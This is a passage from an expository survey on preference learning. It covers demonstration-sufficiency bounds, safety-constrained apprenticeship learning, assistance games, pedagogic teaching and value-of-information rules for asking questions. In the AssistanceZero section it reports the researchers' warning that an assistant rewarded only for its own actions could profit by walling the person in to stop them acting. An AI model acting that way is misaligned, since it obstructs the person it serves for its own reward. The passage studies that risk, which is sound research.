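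Kazantzidis and colleagues found that these reasons can make the deployed agent significantly safer in the respects people mention, though it sometimes performs worse or becomes less safe in other respects. Their proof that the learned reward prioritises safety shows only that training gives more weight to safety comparisons. The agent still adds up rewards, so enough extra progress could outweigh a short drive across the grass. DROPJ also needs data for its model, preferably including some failures, such as a vehicle gently stopping against foam barriers.

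### How an apprentice can tell that it has seen enough

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, imagine a hospital robot that arrives from the factory with a policy for lifting an average patient out of bed. Before the robot lifts a patient with a back injury, an experienced person demonstrates how. The robot then estimates how much worse its policy might be than the best policy for what the demonstrator wants. If the possible difference is too large, it asks for another demonstration.

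The robot can't calculate its loss under the true reward, which it doesn't know, but it can calculate the loss under each reward it considers plausible:

1. Draw many reward functions from the belief, using Bayesian IRL.
2. For each one, calculate the robot's loss, or regret, as if that reward were the true one.
3. Sort these losses and report a high quantile, for example the number that 95% of them don't exceed.

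In finance, this quantile is called *value at risk*. The robot can stop learning once the quantile falls below a limit the person chose.

In the earlier household robot example, the policy of going around the rug has a loss of 0 if the owner wants a clean rug (goal A) and 1 if the owner wants a quick arrival (goal B). Suppose the owner will accept a loss of up to 0.5, and each answer favours A as strongly as the answer about the tray did.

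| Evidence so far | Probability of A | Probability of losing 1 | 95% bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | 0.77 | 0.23 | 1 |
| One demonstration, one answer | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| One demonstration, two answers | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |

The robot can stop after the second answer. With a 99% bound it would need two more answers like these.

In practice the robot has only a limited number of samples from its belief, so the quantile itself is an estimate. Brown and Niekum allow for this by moving further up the sorted list. With N samples, a quantile α and 95% confidence, the robot reports the loss at position

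Nα + 1.645 √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½,

rounded up. For a 95% bound from 100 samples, this is the 99th smallest loss instead of the 95th. In the last row of the table about four of the 100 losses would be 1, so the robot would have to keep asking. With 10,000 samples it would report the 9,536th loss, which is very likely to be 0, and could stop.

The quantile does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose the robot is 96% sure of A and considers the shortcut from the earlier example, which is worth 1 under A and −20 under B. Staying put is worth 0. The 95% bound on the robot's loss is 0, although there is a 4% chance of losing 20. The average loss over the worst 5% of cases is about 16. Brown and Niekum note that other measures of risk can replace the quantile, and the average of the worst cases seems a better choice for a robot that lifts patients.

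### How well the bound works

The same researchers tested the bound more fully in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In 200 random grid worlds, the 95% confidence bound on the loss averaged 0.94 after a single demonstration. Under Syed and Schapire's formula, it would take 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee a loss that low. Across different numbers of demonstrations, the true loss stayed within the new bound 98% of the time.

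The improvement comes partly from using the demonstrator's actions. In a driving test, the apprentice saw one safe demonstration and had to rank three policies. One drove safely but preferred the right lane, one ignored other cars, and one tried to hit them. The new bound ranked them correctly. A worst-case bound based only on feature totals ranked the safe policy last, because that policy's lane use differed most from the demonstrator's and collisions were too rare to make much difference to the totals.

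However, the bound depends on the apprentice's model of the person. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time. The bound was reliable when the apprentice assumed a moderately reliable demonstrator, with β above 1 and no more than 10. At β = 50, the bound was often lower than the true loss because the apprentice treated random actions as evidence about the goal. An apprentice that trusts its demonstrator too much will therefore become confident too early and stop learning.

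Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the bound into a rule with a limit that a non-expert can set. A limit in raw reward units means little to most people, so their method divides the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one. With a limit of 0.1, the apprentice may lose at most a tenth of that gap.

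Stopping once the learned policy no longer changes was wrong much more often than using the bound, because several similar demonstrations can leave a policy unchanged without providing any information about situations they don't cover. Holding back some demonstrations as a test set was about as accurate as the bound but required more demonstrations.

Eleven people then taught the apprentice in a grid world and a driving task. With a limit of 0.3, the bound let them stop after demonstrating about 22% of the states in the grid and 25% in the driving task. The other two rules required between 45% and 69%. People also rated the policies learned under the bound slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A limit of 0.3 is lenient for anything dangerous, since it allows the apprentice to fall short of the best policy by almost a third of the gap between that policy and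 random behaviour.

### Getting there with fewer questions

An apprentice can also reach its stopping point sooner by choosing which situations to ask about. When Trinh and colleagues let an apprentice request a demonstration from the state where its possible loss was greatest, it needed about 13% fewer demonstrated states.

Some plausible rules for choosing what to ask waste questions. Under one earlier rule, the apprentice asks for demonstrations starting where the person's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues tested this rule in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using a grid with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally useless, so a noisily rational person picks one at random. The apprentice kept asking for demonstrations from the jail and learned nothing. Another rule can lead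 the apprentice to ask about the exact value of an action it already knows is best.

Bajgar and colleagues instead have the apprentice choose demonstrations to learn about its own mistakes. For each state and each alternative action, it considers whether its current choice is at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse or seriously worse. It then requests the demonstration it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about these classifications.

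In the grid with the jail, this method found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 random versions. In a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting squares, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached 90% confidence that its regret was below 0.1 by the 50th question. In a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, asking where the possible loss was greatest worked about as well as the newer method.

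The paper also proves that the method will eventually reach any chosen level of regret and confidence, the first such proof for imperfect demonstrators. However, its bound on the number of questions is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is about 1.5 trillion questions to reach the level that the experiment reached in 50. The method also assumes that the apprentice knows β and how its surroundings work, and so far it has been tested only in grid worlds.

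Sometimes no question about the current environment will help. In the earlier example where the right lane was also the only smooth one, the driver's choices couldn't show which of the two features mattered. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) lets the apprentice imagine a different environment. The apprentice draws several possible rewards from its belief, generates a route for each as if that reward were the true one, and asks the person to compare two of the routes. A second search, explained in a later version of the paper, *CRED* (2026), changes the environment itself to make the comparison as informative as possible. For example, it could put the smooth surface on the left. In grid worlds and on real street maps, the method learned rewards more accurately, and those rewards carried over better to new environments.

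People also overlook things when they teach. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot asks about the features that the person's teaching covered poorly, and explains to the person which features to pay attention to. In simulations with few questions, targeting the questions this way improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more.

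### Limits that hold for any inferred goal

An apprentice can have low regret and still be dangerous if the demonstrator accepted a lot of risk, and its inference can make the risk worse. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, built an 8-by-8 grid with some unsafe squares. Moves sometimes went in a random direction, and the demonstrator's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps. The apprentice received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which happened to avoid those squares. It learned where the goal was but not that the unsafe squares were bad, and its policy had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

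To address this, Zhou and Li state the safety limit separately from the reward. For example, the designer may require that the apprentice have at most a 20% chance of entering an unsafe square within 64 steps. A *model checker*, a program that calculates whether a system satisfies a formal requirement, tests each policy the apprentice proposes. The check uses the policy and a model of the environment but not the inferred reward, so the limit applies whatever goal the apprentice has inferred.

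If a policy fails, the checker returns a *counterexample*, a set of paths into danger whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and three such paths have probabilities of 12%, 9% and 5%. The first two form a counterexample because they add up to 21%. The apprentice computes the feature totals of these paths and treats them as examples of what to avoid.

The search is an extension of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method. In each round, the apprentice chooses reward weights w to make the smallest value of

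w · [k(μ_E − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex)]

as large as possible. Here μ_E is the demonstrator's feature totals, μ_π and μ_π′ are the totals of policies that have already passed the check, and μ_cex is the totals of a counterexample. The first difference moves the apprentice towards the demonstrator and the second moves it away from danger. At k = 1 only the demonstrator counts, as in the original method. Each failed check lowers k, and each policy that passes resets it to 1. The apprentice stops when a safe policy matches the demonstrator closely enough or when lowering k further makes no real difference. In the second case it returns the closest safe policy it has found.

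With a 20% limit, the grid-world apprentice ended with a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe square. With a 5% limit, the chance was 4.2%, much lower than the demonstrator's own. In another task, the apprentice had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps:

| Limit on the chance of a violation | Calculated chance of a violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None (Abbeel and Ng's method) | 49.1% | 165 |
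| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The apprentice balanced the pole for longer with a 10% limit than with a 30% one, so a tighter limit doesn't always hurt performance. At 5%, though, performance clearly suffered. In a third task, where a car had to climb a hill without speeding near the top, a 20% limit made the apprentice so cautious that it never arrived in time.

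The safest policy for the cart lets the pole fall. The written rule allows this because it forbids a steep pole angle only when the cart is also far from the centre. The checker enforces what the designer wrote, and the designer can still specify the wrong thing, even though a short list of forbidden events is easier to write than a full reward function.

The guarantee also requires at least one safe policy for the search to start from and an accurate model of the environment for the checker. A safe starting policy is often easy to find. The grid-world agent, for example, can just stay where it is, but the search may then find nothing better. Zhou and Li built the cart's model from sampled data, so the percentages apply to the model and may not hold exactly for the cart itself.

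*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this last condition. Its method searches for a policy that performs well and has a verified probability of staying safe for a set number of steps, when neither the environment's behaviour nor the reward is known in advance. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) uses safe demonstrations to infer which states are risky when the reward is known but nobody has written down the limits. This method balances caution against reward, so unlike Zhou and Li's, it doesn't enforce a fixed maximum risk.

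*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) identifies a region of states from which a copied policy is guaranteed to reach its best success rate despite small changes in the surroundings. Outside that region, the robot can decline to start. Tests on a simulated and a real robot arm supported the guarantee, and a recovery policy derived from the same analysis improved performance.

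## Should the person perform the task normally or teach it?

Most of the methods so far assume that the demonstrator does the task as well as possible, as if nobody were learning from it. People who want others to understand them often behave differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) give the example of cooking chicken in *Showing versus Doing*, a study first presented in 2016. A cook making dinner simply washes their hands, but a cook teaching a beginner may draw attention to it so the beginner sees that raw meat mustn't touch the other food. It is fairly easy to decide whether a demonstrator should do this for a robot, but harder to decide whether the robot should expect it.

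### The assistance game

To study teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the person and the robot as two players in one game. An *assistance game* has:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities, which depend on the state and on both players' actions
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players receive
- starting probabilities for the state and the goal, and a discount factor.

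At the start, the person sees the goal θ, while the robot knows only how probable each goal is. At every time step, both players see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and collect the same reward. Although the rules require neither teaching nor learning, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

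In most games with private information, a player's best move can depend on everything that has happened, because each player has to work out what the other has seen. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game is equivalent to a problem with a single decision-maker, called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP with part of the state hidden.

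The proof imagines a coordinator who sees only what both players see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "make staples if you prefer staples, otherwise make paperclips". The coordinator doesn't know θ, so the past matters only through the current state and the probability of each goal, which is the robot's belief. So at least one best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, and a robot that keeps its belief up to date can discard the demonstrations.

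This pair is the best the two players could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ, but a real person and robot usually haven't agreed on anything. Finding the pair also takes a lot of computation, since the coordinator has to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each goal. With four actions and six goals, there are 4,096 such rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid this in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the person knows the goal, the planner can directly calculate their best action for each goal and discard the other rules. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this reduced the time to find the robot's best policy from 395 seconds to 0.11.

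### Acting on the average goal

In the apprenticeship version of the game, the robot's belief stays fixed after the learning phase, so in deployment the robot has to choose one policy for all the goals it still considers possible. A policy's average value over those goals equals its value under the average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore conclude that the robot should act as if the mean θ under its belief were the true one (their Theorem 2). This extends Ramachandran and Amir's result about mean rewards.

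In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with every θ equally likely. The person makes two items in any combination, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot knows that this person makes two staples exactly when θ is below 1/3. After seeing two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It then makes 90 staples, which have an expected value of 75, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.

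### Why the best demonstration isn't expert behaviour

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above 0.5. Making one of each is just as good only when θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose the robot expects this behaviour and the person's true θ is 0.49.

| The person makes | Value at once | The robot's mean θ | The robot makes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
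| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 |

The expert choice earns 0.02 more immediately, but the robot takes it as a sign of a much stronger preference for staples than the person has. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. So expert behaviour isn't always the person's best response, even when the robot expects it (Theorem 3).

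Once both players adapt to each other, the person makes one of each item whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. At the lower limit, 92 staples (two from the person and 90 from the robot) are worth the same as 51 of each item. The person now acts partly to show the robot what they prefer, and the robot has to interpret the action with that in mind.

The theorem shows that teaching can beat expert behaviour, but it doesn't guarantee a large gain. At θ = 0.5, the adapted pair earns 51, compared with 46 from making only staples. Averaged over all values of θ, though, the gain is about 0.27 on a total of 69, because most people in this game have a clear preference and their expert choice already conveys it well enough.

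### Instructive demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected a larger benefit from teaching in a navigation task, where the person has to convey the value of a whole map through one route. The reward at each square of their grid was a weighted sum of features, each strongest around a known centre. The robot inferred the weights with maximum-entropy IRL.

Finding the best possible demonstration would have taken too much computation, so they approximated it. Their simulated teacher first calculates φ_θ, the feature totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with the true goal θ. It then chooses the route τ that maximises

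φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the feature totals of that route. The first term is the reward the teacher collects along the way, and the second penalises routes whose totals would mislead the robot. The number η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be understood.

In one example the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The instructive route visited both areas, and the robot's estimate of the reward was much more accurate.

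The researchers compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn rewards, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward and of the behaviour it implies. For both estimates, the advantage was larger with 3 features. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret each route, which few human teachers would know.

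A follow-up experiment varied how reliable the robot expected the demonstrator to be. Regret was lowest when it expected moderately noisy behaviour. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfection, many different goals share the same best route, so the teacher can't show it which of them is right. A robot that expects some noise also takes into account *how much* better one route is than another, which differs between goals even when the best route is the same.

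### How people actually teach

Ho and colleagues tested whether people change their behaviour when they teach. In their first experiment, 60 online participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. The researchers paid half of them for reaching the right goal and the other half for how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one way of getting there made the destination clearer from the start. Those teaching chose it in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

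In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player two points. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people teaching it wandered across several safe colours and looped back over them. The teachers returned to squares they had already visited an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for people doing the task. Extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. An ordinary IRL algorithm, which treats all behaviour as expert behaviour, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the others. So people can help a robot by teaching even if its designers didn't plan for them to teach.

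People also teach in ways that aren't demonstrations. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots learning tasks and asked how they would help. Some said they would demonstrate the task, while others would give praise, corrections or a map of the room, or deliberately leave the robot alone. The participants couldn't intervene, so the study shows what people are inclined to do, not how well it would work.

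A person can also teach through comparisons by choosing what to compare. A robot has to choose its question without knowing the answer, so it gains at most one bit per question on average. A teacher who knows the goal can pick a pair that rules out, say, three-quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives the robot two bits. In simulations from *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), robots needed about 1.6 rounds per feature when they chose the comparisons and 0.8 when an ideal teacher did.

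That teacher knew exactly what the robot had already learned. When four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons, some of their teaching was redundant and the figure rose to about 1.1. It fell to 0.95 when the robot began each turn by showing something it had learned, chosen to correct what that teacher thought it knew. In an experiment with 101 people, doing this brought the robot's final belief slightly closer to the true reward.

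### A robot that expects teaching

All of this supports having the person teach, but building a robot that assumes the person is teaching is a further step. Researchers call a person *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly for what those actions convey, and a robot *pragmatic* if it interprets the actions with that in mind. A *literal* robot assumes that the person is just doing the task.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a kitchen example. The person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. The person then waits instead of chopping spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it starts on the soup, while a literal robot doesn't make this inference.

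With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable person (β = 5), the pedagogic person and pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time. A literal robot paired with a person acting as a solo expert did so 46% of the time. With a very noisy person (β = 1), the rates fell to 29% and 24%, so subtle signals help little if the person often sends the wrong one.

These figures come from changing both players' behaviour at once. Malik and colleagues varied them separately in a similar game, and the person's behaviour made most of the difference. Averaged over several kinds of robot, teams succeeded more than 90% of the time when the person taught. When the person didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if the person was also noisy. In that game, a robot could benefit from teaching without expecting it. With a person who taught, a robot that expected a perfectly rational solo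 expert did as well as the robots that expected teaching, succeeding 100% of the time, or 97% with noise.

### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a case in which it can't. A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build either a "wide" or a "tall" shape. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person is about to place the third. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall one needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

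Suppose the person wants the wide shape, and the robot's belief in it is b. The person places a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, and that someone who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the wide shape becomes

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is the *inference ceiling*, the highest belief in the wide shape that a literal robot can reach in one step, however rational it assumes the person to be. If b is 0.2, the new belief is 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had placed their block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and finished it with a block at the side. Both moves lead to the same wrong shape whenever b is below 1/3.

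The analysis leaves out moves that fit neither goal, such as putting a block far away. A robot that saw such a move would probably stop, so the person may still be able to interrupt it, but they have no way to get the shape they want.

### How expecting teaching breaks the ceiling

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's pragmatic robot works through four levels of reasoning:

1. A solo expert does the task and ignores the robot.
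2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching the solo expert. It usually chooses the action that looks best to it, but sometimes makes mistakes.
3. A pedagogic person chooses the action that works out best given how the literal robot will respond.
4. The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching the pedagogic person.

The literal robot's occasional mistakes are what separate the two goals. Let b be 0.2 again. Each correctly placed block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1, and the literal robot chooses with β = 1. After a block at the side, it is somewhat unsure and places its own block at the side 34% of the time. After a block on top, it is certain of the tall shape and wrongly puts another on top only 12% of the time. The pedagogic person can therefore expect these rewards:

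| The person wants | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The wide shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A solo expert who wants the tall shape has no preference between placing a block on top and placing it at the side. A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape prefers to place it on top, because that leaves the robot less room for error. Each shape then has its own best move, so a block at the side means "wide" and a block on top means "tall". A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side becomes certain that the person wants the wide shape and completes it, whatever the robot believed at the start.

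The paper proves that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies under certain conditions. The proof assumes that every goal has its own best teaching actions, with no action shared between goals. It also assumes that the team can teach and still get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal all along. An algorithm can check both conditions before the robot acts. The paperclip game fails them, since it has only three human actions for infinitely many goals, and teaching lowers the reward by 0.02 at θ = 0.49.

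The third condition, that the players are almost perfectly rational, may be the hardest to meet. If the pragmatic robot assumes a person with β = 5, a block at the side raises its belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. If it assumes β = 1, the belief rises only to 0.31 and the robot builds the wrong shape again. The imagined literal robot, however, must not be too reliable. If it chose with β = 10 instead of 1, the difference between the person's two options would shrink to about 0.0025, and the pragmatic robot would need to assume a person with β above about 550 to build the right shape.

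The person and the learner also need to share a convention for what each action means. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue to ask for blue is the natural convention, but pressing blue to ask for red works just as well if both expect it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac choose between such conventions by starting both sides' reasoning from how an expert would act alone, which works if a real person would start there too.

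### When the person isn't teaching

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask which mistake is worse, interpreting a teacher literally or interpreting an ordinary performer as a teacher. They prove that the second is never better than the first in any game where the two players share a reward:

pragmatic robot, teaching person ≥ literal robot, teaching person ≥ literal robot, ordinary person ≥ pragmatic robot, ordinary person.

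The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person. Teaching is by definition an improvement when the robot is literal. The literal robot is the best response to an ordinary person, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

Their example is a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. The person walks on the pavement. An ordinary person would do this half the time even if grass were fine, so a literal robot that started at even odds is now two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden. This is the inference ceiling again, with b = 0.5. A pragmatic robot is certain, because a teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed. Such a strong conclusion helps the person in the block game, but it is a mistake here if the person just happened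 to take the pavement.

The block game shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and everyone is fully rational. The teams then build the right shape this often:

| | The person teaches | The person acts normally |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right for 80% of people and wrong for the other 20%. The pragmatic robot is right for everyone who teaches, but it fails half of the people who want the tall shape and don't know that a block at the side now means something else. On average, the pragmatic robot does better only if more than half of people teach.

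Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues, using a model of teaching from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. As expected, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were only doing the task. Surprisingly, the literal robot was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal one with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

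One reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the ordinary model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In a simulated population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways.

A more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help the robot. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks. If people take an action only when they have one particular goal, a robot can infer that goal from the action even if it badly misjudges how often people take it. Errors matter more for actions that fit several goals, and a model can be more accurate overall but still misjudge those actions. They suggest focusing on making robots easier to teach.

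### The 2026 reply

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the person does, whether or not its model of the person is accurate, and so gives the person more control over the outcome. This is true in the block game. The person can get the pragmatic robot to build whichever shape they want by choosing the right move, but no move makes the literal robot build the wide shape.

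This doesn't refute Milli and Dragan, because control is about what a person *could* achieve, and their experiment measured how well robots understood what people actually did. Someone who doesn't know the convention benefits little from the extra control, at least until the robot has misunderstood them a few times. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in the simulated block game, so they have no evidence on how quickly people would learn the convention.

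Designers could also tell people how the robot will interpret their actions. Malik and colleagues tested this in a pilot study where 12 people cooked with one robot that interpreted their actions as teaching and one that didn't, and knew which was which. The first robot did clearly better when there were five possible recipes and about the same when there were fewer, and ten of the 12 people preferred it. Most participants had technical backgrounds and each task lasted only two moves, so teaching was probably easier for them than it would be for most people in a real kitchen.

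## When should an assistant act, ask or wait?

People who ask an assistant for help usually want to get started without having to teach it first. Nobody knows in advance which questions will matter, so an assistant that does all its learning before deployment will ask about situations that never come up. It will also ignore evidence it could get later without asking. For example, a household robot might lay the table with the best china, and its owner might put the plates back in the cupboard. If the robot stopped learning before deployment, it will get them out again the next evening.

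Acting can be the quickest way to find out what someone wants. In an example from *AssistanceZero*, an assistant helping to build a house makes the walls too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the rest. Some tasks hardly depend on the details of the goal. Once the person has outlined the foundations, for example, the assistant can dig them out without knowing what the roof will look like.

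Other mistakes are much harder to undo. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). That assistant should have asked first, but one that asked before moving each file would be useless too.

### When a question is worth its cost

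Suppose the assistant has a belief b over the possible goals, and let G(a, θ) be the value of action a if the goal is θ. If the assistant acts now, its best action has an average value of

V_act = max over a of E_b[G(a, θ)].

If it asks a question first, it can choose a different action after each answer. An answer m changes the belief from b to b_m, so asking is worth

V_ask = E_m[ max over a of E_b_m[G(a, θ)] ] − c,

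where c is the cost of asking, mostly the person's time and patience. The assistant should ask if V_ask is greater than V_act. In other words, it should ask if the value of information, which is the expected improvement in its decision, is greater than c. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply this rule to language models. They use "value of information" for the whole expected reward after the answer instead of the improvement, but the decision comes out the same.

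Apart from the time and trouble it takes, asking a question can't make the assistant worse off on average. Its possible beliefs after hearing the answer average out to its current belief, so it could always ignore the answer and do as well as before. It does better on average whenever some possible answer would change what it does. This assumes that the assistant interprets the answer correctly and that the same actions are still available afterwards. An assistant that stops to ask about a burning pan may lose its best option while it waits for the reply.

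### Deleting files or moving them to the bin

Suppose a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop, and the assistant is 90% sure the user wants the old files gone. Removing unwanted files is worth 10, leaving everything alone is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1. The assistant can either delete the files permanently or move them to a recycle bin, in which case a mistake would only slightly annoy the user.

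| | Permanent deletion | Recycle bin |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the user wants the files gone | 10 | 10 |
| Value if the user wants to keep them | −100 | −3 |
| Average value of removing them now | −1 | 8.7 |
| Average value of asking first | 8 | 8 |
| Best choice | Ask | Act |

The request and the belief are the same in both columns. With permanent deletion, the best the assistant can do without asking is to leave the files alone, so getting an answer raises its average result from 0 to 9. With the recycle bin, an answer raises it only from 8.7 to 9, which is too little to justify asking.

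If p is the chance that the user wants to keep the files and L is the loss from wrongly removing them, asking beats removing them at once when

p × L > c.

So the assistant should be more than 99% sure before it deletes anything permanently, but two-thirds sure is enough for the recycle bin. If it thinks the user probably wants to keep the files, with p above 90%, a question isn't worthwhile either, because the chance of a useful "yes" is too small to cover the cost. It should then leave the files alone and wait for more evidence. (Waiting for permission can also be a safety measure, which a later section covers.)

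The figure of −3 assumes that the user notices the mistake. If half of such mistakes go unnoticed until the bin is automatically emptied, the average loss is 51.5 instead of 3. A 10% chance of losing that much is worse than a certain loss of 1, so the assistant should ask after all. Designers who rely on mistakes being easy to correct therefore need some idea of how closely people check the assistant's work.

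The rule also differs from simply reducing uncertainty. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be short of disk space or to just dislike clutter. Asking which is true would give it one bit of information, while asking whether to delete the files would give it only about 0.47 bits, because it already expects a "yes". But if the user's reason doesn't affect whether the files should be deleted, an assistant that chose questions by information alone would ask about the reason and still not know whether to delete them.

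### Helping to build an unknown house

The assistant in *AssistanceZero* can't ask questions, so it has to choose between acting and waiting. It plays Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, with a person in a world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. The person wants to build a particular house, and only the person can see the plan. Both players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Each correct placement or removal earns them both 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them both 1 point.

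There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and more than 20,000 possible actions, although most are invalid at any given moment. The assistant can't consider each house individually, but the houses have enough structure for it to make useful guesses. The researchers trained it on one set of houses and tested it on another.

They first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a policy directly according to the reward it collects. PPO easily learned to build a house when it had the plan, but without the plan the assistant didn't help at all.

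The policy ends up building almost nothing, which the paper attributes to noise in the reward. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, so even a sensible guess about a block will sometimes lose a point. Leaving aside what the assistant could learn from the person's reaction, a block is only worth placing if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and an untrained assistant is rarely that sure. The clearest pattern early in training is therefore that placing and breaking blocks loses points.

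One of the researchers' adjustments to PPO was to reward the assistant only for its own actions. This made the signal less noisy and helped slightly. But they warn that training this way no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from acting. Suppose the house needs 100 more blocks. Under the shared reward, the assistant gets 100 points whoever places them. If only its own blocks count, it loses a possible point each time the person places one, so it could earn more by walling the person in.

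The method that worked separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search this way because it is given the rules and the score. An assistant isn't told which blocks are correct or what the person will do next, so a neural network predicts both. For each position in the world, the network gives a probability for every type of block, including air. The search then uses these probabilities to estimate how many points a sequence of actions would earn.

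The network learns to predict houses by comparing its predictions with the actual plans of the training houses, which is a much clearer signal than the points. With a simulated person, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
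| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well without search during testing, so its lead over PPO doesn't come from extra computation at that stage. But AssistanceZero also plans ahead during training and PPO doesn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the lead comes from separating prediction and action.

### Which simulated person to train with

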